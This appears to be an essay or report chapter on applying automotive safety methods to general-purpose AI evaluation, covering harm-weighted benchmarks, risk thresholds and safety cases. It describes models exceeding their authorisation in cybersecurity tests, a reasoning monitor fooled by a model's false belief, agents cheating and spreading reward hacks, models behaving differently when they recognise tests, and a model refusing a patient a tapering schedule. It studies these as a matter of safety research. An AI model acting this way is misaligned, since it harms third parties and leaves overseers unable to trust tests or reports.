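This is a reasonable way to test whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, as Jackson and colleagues set out to do. Artificial Analysis (2025) also justifies penalising guesses by their consequences, arguing that a model should never make up facts, whereas a failed attempt at writing new code can still be useful. Weighting each question by harm would be difficult because the questions don't specify who will use the answer or for what. For example, the wrong year for a court case does no harm in a quiz but could mislead a judge in a legal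 brief.

Some tests of longer tasks come a little closer to the driving approach. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document with a "material hallucination", even if it meets every other criterion. The scoring separates material errors from trivial ones but treats all material errors alike.

### Weighting errors by harm

Medical researchers have gone further in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which started from 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for written advice. The researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take in these cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Physicians then rated how far each action's benefit outweighed its harm, and how severe the harm would be if a doctor wrongly took or omitted the action. They used the World Health Organization's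 definitions of severity, and an error counted as severe only if three physicians agreed.

The team tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an urgent test. AA-Omniscience gives an unanswered question a neutral score of zero, so its scores would barely reflect this kind of failure.

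Wu and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the doctor did nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system did better than that, although most doctors would do something. The percentages describe possible harm, since no patient received the advice. They may be somewhat too high, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it.

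Gringras (2026) found omissions hard to score in *IatroBench*, a test of 60 medical scenarios. The test scores harm from what a model does separately from harm from what it leaves out, and gives emergencies up to four times the weight of scenarios in which caution is correct. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of a sedative left and can't get another prescription, and stopping suddenly could cause seizures. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five graded answers, but gave one in all five when a psychiatrist asked.

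A detailed evaluation of such answers found some harm from omission in 551 of them, but a second AI grader, using a simpler scoring guide, found none in 477 of those. Two physicians who used the simpler guide agreed with that grader about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras concludes that the guide caused the discrepancy, because under it a refusal that refers the patient to accessible help can hardly score badly. The results show that a harm-weighted score can depend heavily on the weighting rules, but they are weak evidence about ordinary medical questions because the scenarios deliberately set caution against helpfulness.

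Physicians' ratings are also slow and expensive to collect. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a panel of language models to score harm instead. This would make larger tests affordable, but the models could all overlook the same harm.

### What the driving method relies on

To see whether a missed pedestrian matters, engineers can run a car's planner with and without the pedestrian and compare the results. They usually can't do this for a chatbot, because the person reading the answer makes the decision. In a randomised trial with 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that access to a language model improved the physicians' plans. But the physicians often left out good recommendations the model had made, and they thought of appropriate actions it had missed. The model's error rate therefore doesn't determine how often patients would be harmed.

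It is easier to test whether an error caused an action when the model is an agent. The agent that deleted the folder made the decision itself, so engineers can restore the files, correct the one fact it got wrong and run it again. If it still deletes the folder, that error wasn't the cause, or at least not the only one.

The driving method also needs a true state of the world to compare with the output. Both invented cases have one, because a pharmacist can calculate the dose and an administrator can compare the files before and after. Many other outputs have no such reference. Specialists can disagree about the best treatment, and nobody can measure whether a user should leave a job. Wu and colleagues replaced the true state with physicians' ratings. For clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, the ratings fell within two points of each other in 95.5% of cases, which shows good agreement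 among experts but doesn't measure a true state.

Comparing different kinds of harm is another difficulty. The danger from a car that misperceives its surroundings is mainly that it will crash, and crash statistics show which kinds of collision are common. A general-purpose model can contribute to injuries, financial losses, psychological harm and loss of privacy, among other harms. Somebody has to either weigh these against each other, deciding for example how many lost files are as bad as a broken arm, or keep a separate scale for each kind. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by counting only harm to patients and leaving out costs.

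A list of possible harms isn't enough to decide which errors matter. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that such lists don't show how likely each harm is in a particular application. To estimate that, evaluators need to know where and how people will use the model. For an automated car, the operational design domain specifies this.

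### An operational domain for each use

Khlaaf proposes such domains for AI systems in general. An evaluator would choose an application, describe the conditions under which the system must behave properly, and assess hazards within those limits. Khlaaf argues that assessing the risk of a general model without such limits is "intractable" because the model has too many possible applications.

The conditions for an agent would include more than roads and weather. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) lists physical surroundings, what the system can perceive, authorisation, social rules, and context such as the time of day. A robot might be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor safely but not be permitted to do so at certain hours. Any safety guarantee applies only within the domain. In the deleted-folder example, the domain could allow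 deletions only in an archive that contains no current work.

According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), tests have to cover all the essential scenarios in the domain, and tree-like lists of conditions are too simple for a complex domain.

Evaluators also need to know how often each kind of use occurs. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 1% of coding questions and 10% of medical ones. If 95% of the questions it receives are about code and the rest are about medicine, its overall error rate is 1.45%, but if half are about medicine, it is 5.5%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds such proportions into its reliability estimates. Without real usage data, its experiments use the sizes of benchmark datasets, which reflect what researchers chose to collect.

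Defining a separate domain for each use seems more workable than defining one for the whole model. A hospital's dosing tool could accept only questions about listed drugs for children weighing 3 to 60 kg, and send each answer to a pharmacist. Its makers could then apply most of the method from automated driving, including estimating how often the pharmacist would catch an error.

An open chatbot is harder to confine. A company can write that its chatbot isn't for medical advice, but parents will still ask it about doses, which would count as reasonably foreseeable misuse under ISO 21448. The company behind the dosing tool may be unable to retrain the underlying model, and the model's developer may never learn that the tool exists. Dividing the domain by use therefore divides responsibility between companies that hold different parts of the evidence.

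### When the assumed domain was not the real one

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

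The tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Leaving them out is standard practice for this kind of test, but it makes sense only if the simulation is isolated. This simulation was not isolated, because one assumption about the domain was false. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often referred to a simulation. It later concluded that it had given too much weight to what the models wrote. In the most serious incident, the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from various points in the record with clearer evidence, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

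These reruns resemble the test that driving engineers apply to a missed pedestrian. If the false belief had been the only cause, weakening it should have made the model more cautious. Anthropic instead diagnosed two forms of misalignment, reasoning biased towards continuing the task and recklessness about the harm this could do. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise.

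A car shouldn't rely on its camera alone to determine whether the camera can see well enough, and a model's own judgement shouldn't be the only evidence of which domain it is operating in. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because it treated the claim that the environment was simulated as true. A direct check of the network connection would not have depended on that reasoning.

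### Accurate but harmful outputs, and misaligned actions

A theory of perception error explains harm that starts with a wrong picture of the world. General-purpose models can also cause harm without one.

| Type | Example | Is the output wrong? | Would greater accuracy help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A tenfold dose | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate but harmful output | A correct home address for a stalker | No | No, it could make matters worse |
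| Misaligned action | An agent correctly identifies the only copy of a project and deletes it anyway, to free space for its task | No | Not by itself |

A single incident can combine these types, as the cybersecurity tests show. The distinction still matters for evaluation, because a model that scored perfectly on AA-Omniscience could give the stalker the address every time.

ISO 21448's term "functional insufficiency" might be broad enough to include all three. A gap in the specification can count as a functional insufficiency even without any misperception, as with the cruise control that follows too closely. The definition quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* covers insufficiencies of the "intended function" itself as well as of its implementation. A chatbot that finds anybody's address on request could have an insufficiency in its intended function.

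Khlaaf's view of safety supports this reading. Khlaaf treats alignment with human values as a type of system requirement, and argues that safety engineers must also consider the harm a system does while meeting its requirements. A broad term would also have a practical benefit, since one safety case would then have to cover every route to the same harm. For example, it would have to cover an agent deleting a company's project files, whether the agent confused two folders or knew what it was deleting.

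But if every harmful act counts as evidence of an insufficiency, the term no longer helps engineers find the cause. ISO distinguishes insufficiencies from faults because they need different remedies, and harmful acts by AI models also need different remedies. Better training data may fix the dosing error, but it won't stop the chatbot from giving out addresses.

The evidence about errors also differs between driving perception and general-purpose models. A stalker can rephrase a request until a chatbot answers it, whereas conditions such as low sun don't adapt to a detector's weaknesses. Misaligned action is also hard to test for, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, which isn't a concern when engineers measure a camera's miss rate in fog. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions less often, and only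 after stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world.

The term fits best where a gap in the specification can harm an ordinary user, such as when a chatbot gives a correct adult dose without asking whether the patient is a child. Deliberate attacks, which ISO 21448 excludes, belong under security, and misaligned action needs its own category and tests. The later part of ISO's chain applies to all three cases, because a backup can restore a deleted folder regardless of why the agent deleted it.

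## Setting risk thresholds and test coverage for general-purpose AI models

Once a company knows which of its model's errors matter, it has to decide how many it can accept and show that the model stays within that limit. Car makers set acceptance criteria before testing, set validation targets at a stated confidence level, argue that their tests cover the operational design domain, and check their safety cases against what happens on the road. These practices depend on conditions that are easier to meet for a car on known roads than for a model that people can ask anything.

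### Criteria fixed before the tests

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" (large-scale) risks from the most advanced models, such as serious cyberattacks. Companies that sign the code commit to specifying in advance when they would accept each systemic risk, and to using these criteria to decide whether to release a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the risk tiers must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities and defined beforehand, so that a company can't relax them just before a release. Each company chooses its own acceptable level of risk, as it does under ISO 21448.

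The leading developers' own frameworks also use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards, for example when a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Companies revise these frameworks often. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares several of them with the Code, lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.1. A threshold may therefore change between one model's tests and the next, so an outsider checking a release needs the version that applied when testing began.

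### From tolerated harm to a capability threshold

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept, which a capability threshold doesn't do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends setting a risk threshold first. The company then models the steps from a capability to the harm and looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. It uses that level to help set a capability threshold, and relies mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to release a model.

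A regulator can derive a risk threshold for an AI model from a tolerable amount of harm, much as a tolerable crash rate can be converted into a permitted rate of missed vehicles. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 cyberattacks on hospitals a year, 1% succeed, and the regulator would tolerate one additional success a year. If the number of attempts stays the same, a new model may raise the success rate to at most 1.1%. But if the model also makes attacks so cheap that criminals attempt 2,000, the same 1.1% gives 22 successes, 12 more than before. A threshold based only on the success rate would not account for the additional attempts.

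Measuring such a small change directly is also impractical. Evaluators could ask people to carry out simulated attacks with and without the model, but they would need about 160,000 attempts in each group to reliably distinguish 1% from 1.1%. Testing whether the model can complete a particular step of an attack is much easier. This is a good reason to base the final decision on a capability threshold, even if a risk threshold helped to set that capability threshold.

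Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for stating the tolerated risk as well, mainly that it ties a company's decisions to the harm that society cares about, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. It also lets companies compare cyberattacks with biological weapons by measuring both in deaths or economic damage, and it prevents them from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. But a company that can't change its limit may be tempted to lower its estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors estimate separate steps of the path to harm, or that regulators check the estimates. As long as the estimates remain unreliable, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

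Copying a risk threshold from another industry wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. In one survey, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The number of separate limits matters too, because it affects the total risk allowed. American rocket launches once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, such as explosive debris, and now have a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI company with a separate limit for each systemic risk should also state their total.

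### No human driver to compare with

A positive risk balance can be assessed for cars because people and automated systems perform the same task on the same roads, and countries record road deaths. Some uses of AI have a similar baseline. For instance, a hospital could compare its dosing tool's error rate with that of its pharmacists. But no person or profession does everything a general-purpose model does, so "no worse than a human" has no single meaning for the whole model. For the risk of an AI system escaping human control, there is no earlier rate to compare with.

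For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit the increase in risk that AI causes, measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It is unclear, however, whether the baseline should be a world without AI or one with the systems already on sale. With the second baseline, ten successive releases that each raise the risk by 5% would all pass a 5% limit, but together they would raise it by 63%.

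A company can also compare a new model with its predecessor, much as GAMAB compares a new transport system with an existing one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a part on "similarly safe or safer models" in a sample framework based mainly on the EU Code (METR, 2025). This comparison is practical because the company can run both models on the same tests, but it is reassuring only to the extent that evidence shows the older model was safe enough.

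### Thirty million conversations

Suppose a company tolerates one serious failure in 10 million conversations. By the zero-event rule, it needs about 30 million conversations without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that its model meets this limit. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would reach that number in a month, far sooner than a test fleet could drive 30 million hours.

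However, the company usually doesn't know what happened after the conversations. A parent who gives a child the wrong dose may never connect the illness with the chatbot, let alone report it. A second model could look for failures but would miss some. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to find cheating by AI models in its tests. The institute checked the monitor against cheating that people had identified, but still treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds.

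The more failures the monitor misses, the longer the test must be. If the monitor catches half of all serious failures, the company needs 60 million conversations without a confirmed failure, or 300 million if the monitor catches a tenth. False alarms also take time to review. At one false alarm per 10,000 conversations, people would have to read 3,000 cases from the original 30 million.

The conversations also have to be independent and resemble later use. If a business sends the chatbot the same automated request 20 million times, those conversations are much weaker evidence than 20 million different questions. Users also change what they ask. For example, a model that always gives the wrong dose of a particular drug would probably pass the test if only one conversation in 100 million were about that drug. If a shortage of other drugs then raised that to one conversation in 10,000, all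 of those users would get the wrong dose, because they all use the same model, and the failure rate would be a thousand times the limit.

AI agents that work together can influence each other directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models on whether agents copy each other's cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Counting each agent as a separate trial can therefore greatly overstate the evidence. In the extreme case, where the agents in each network all cheat or all behave well, 30 million agents amount to only about 117,000 independent trials.

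Attackers look for failures instead of encountering them by chance, so a company can learn very little about them from a month of ordinary conversations. The security company Gray Swan pays people to try to break through models' safeguards. In its November 2026 competition, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the most resistant of 24 models failed in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one success after about 1,000 attempts on the first model and about 25 on the second. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works.

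The zero-event rule still works well for a narrow tool whose results people check. If a hospital's pharmacists check every dose that a tool suggests, and the hospital tolerates one serious error in 100,000 answers, it needs about 300,000 checked answers without a serious error. The pharmacists can catch errors during the test, so the hospital doesn't have to put patients at risk to collect the evidence. When the supplier updates the model, the hospital has to restart the count or justify keeping it, as a car maker does after a software update.

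### An exam of easy questions

Tests of the same dosing tool could come close to complete coverage. With 100 drugs, 58 weights (3 to 60 kg in whole kilograms) and two units, a computer could test all 11,600 combinations in a day. The tests would still not cover every way of wording the question. For a general-purpose model, nobody can list all the parameters that tests would need to vary.

Small variations in a question can affect whether a model answers correctly, even when most people find the question easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four closely related variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they succeeded consistently across repeated tries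 and variants in 86% of families.

Asking a model each question once rather than repeatedly is like testing a car with one pedestrian speed rather than many. A developer that asked each question once would have missed many of the weaknesses. The score on a single try is still more relevant to a person who asks a single question, but the stricter score matters more when a business runs the same kind of task thousands of times and can't check each result.

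Neither score is a failure rate for ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam deliberately contains a larger share of difficult cases than a random sample would. The list of skills also has gaps. It was drawn from failures people had shared online, published lists of failures and elementary exams, and people are more likely to share an absurd answer about coffee mugs than a plausible but wrong dose, which they may not notice. The finished exam covers 20 of the 23 skills on the list.

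Test coverage is therefore a workable requirement within a declared domain. For a general-purpose model as a whole, a developer can report which tasks it tested and how consistently the model performed, but a coverage percentage would mostly depend on which tasks the developer chose to list.

### Cheating per run and cheating per hour

Gray Swan's public tracker of AI safety tests, launched in December 2026, shows why a rate per test isn't a rate of harm. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

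These figures are useful for comparing models because each model has the same opportunities to cheat in the test. They don't show how often an agent cheats in real work, because that also depends on how often it has an opportunity. If situations like those in the test arise once per 1,000 hours, an agent that cheats in 0.8% of them would cheat once per 125,000 hours. If they arise every ten hours, the same agent would cheat once per 1,250 hours.

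The average can also hide a dangerous scenario. An agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 has the same 0.8% average as one that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. If the company mainly uses agents for tasks like the one in that scenario, the average understates its risk by a factor of 25. Before using the results in a safety argument, the company should weight each scenario by how often its own agents encounter it and how much harm cheating there would cause.

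### Models that recognise a test

Even perfectly chosen scenarios are weak evidence if the model behaves differently during tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some of tests and some of real use, and asked them which were which. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction about 89% of the time. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

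A model may distinguish test prompts from real ones without being asked to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell the two apart from the internal activity of each of the six models examined, although this doesn't show that the models used the difference.

Researchers disagree about how much this recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites a 2026 study of open-weight models, which anyone can download, in which such changes had little or no effect on the answers. The direction of the effect can also vary, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may take more risks, as in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

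Suppose a model fails seriously in one of 1,000 real conversations but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the test conversations, the tests will show one failure in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests will show no failures, even if 30 million more are run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

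More realistic tests can reduce the problem, though some tasks will always look like tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that this matters less if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be equally likely to treat them as tests there. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. A developer could then give less weight to a good result on a test that the model easily recognises.

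### Safety cases for AI models

A safety case can make these doubts explicit by stating what each piece of evidence is supposed to prove. In 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, published *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The template's main claim is that a model lacks the capabilities to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. It divides this claim by the ways someone could use the model to cause harm. For each of these, the developer chooses tasks that stand in for a real attack, specifies the test conditions and reports the results.

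The argument depends on how closely the tasks match a real attack. If a model fails a simulated attack because it had too little time or the wrong tools, a determined criminal might still succeed with it. Developers can also no longer claim that some models are incapable of such attacks. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests, so a safety case for them would have to rely on safeguards and monitoring.

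An important objection to borrowing from safety engineering is that engineers usually know much more about their systems than AI developers know about theirs. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on past AI incidents, that nobody understands well why the models fail, and that the worst events may be rare or entirely unforeseen. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. If a safety case states a particular level of risk, readers could therefore mistake a guess for a measurement.

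Their reply is to collect data on near misses and smaller harms, and to treat risk estimates as one consideration among several until those estimates improve. This is convincing for common failures such as deleted files, where small losses can reveal the causes of large ones, but less so for a catastrophe that has no smaller version. A safety case for such a catastrophe is still useful for exposing weak assumptions, but attaching a precise probability to its top-level claim would be misleading.

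Another objection is that a general-purpose model is like electricity, with so many uses that its maker can't foresee or be responsible for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that the same problem arises in law, which doesn't hold people liable for everything they help to cause. Regulators can specify which effects count. They suggest focusing on single events that cause large-scale harm, especially where no downstream company could be held accountable.

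### Monitoring after release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can observe how people use it and can replace it for everyone at once, which is easier than recalling thousands of cars. It can't do this once people have downloaded the model. A safety case for a downloadable model therefore has to show that the model is safe enough without later corrections.

User reports can reveal new kinds of failure but not how common they are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and rates 121 of them as severe. The reports are unverified, and the collection doesn't count the tasks that went well, so the 121 severe cases could have come from a million tasks or a billion.

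A developer can estimate an error rate by testing a specific claim from its safety case. Suppose the claim is that at most one in 10,000 deletions by its agents removes something the user wanted to keep. If the agents make a million deletions a day, at most 100 of those should be mistakes. The developer could check this without relying on the agents' own reports by counting how often users restore a file soon after an agent deletes it. If users restore 400 files a day, the claim is probably wrong, although some users may have changed their minds.

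Finding a failure doesn't always stop it from spreading. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. A developer that blocks one agent's cheat may therefore also have to remove it from the records other agents can read and check whether those agents have already copied it.

| Practice | Condition needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria fixed before testing | Measurable capability thresholds linked to a tolerated level of harm, with outside checks on the estimates | Transfers with changes |
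| Validation targets with stated confidence | Known outcomes, independent trials and a test that resembles later use | Transfers to narrow tools with checked results; fails for open chatbots and deliberate attacks |
| Coverage arguments | A declared domain, and evidence that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use | Transfers with changes to narrow tools; fails for a whole general-purpose model |
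| Safety cases with in-service monitoring | Explicit assumptions, access to data from real use and the ability to change or withdraw the model | Transfers with changes to models on the developer's servers; monitoring largely fails for downloaded models |
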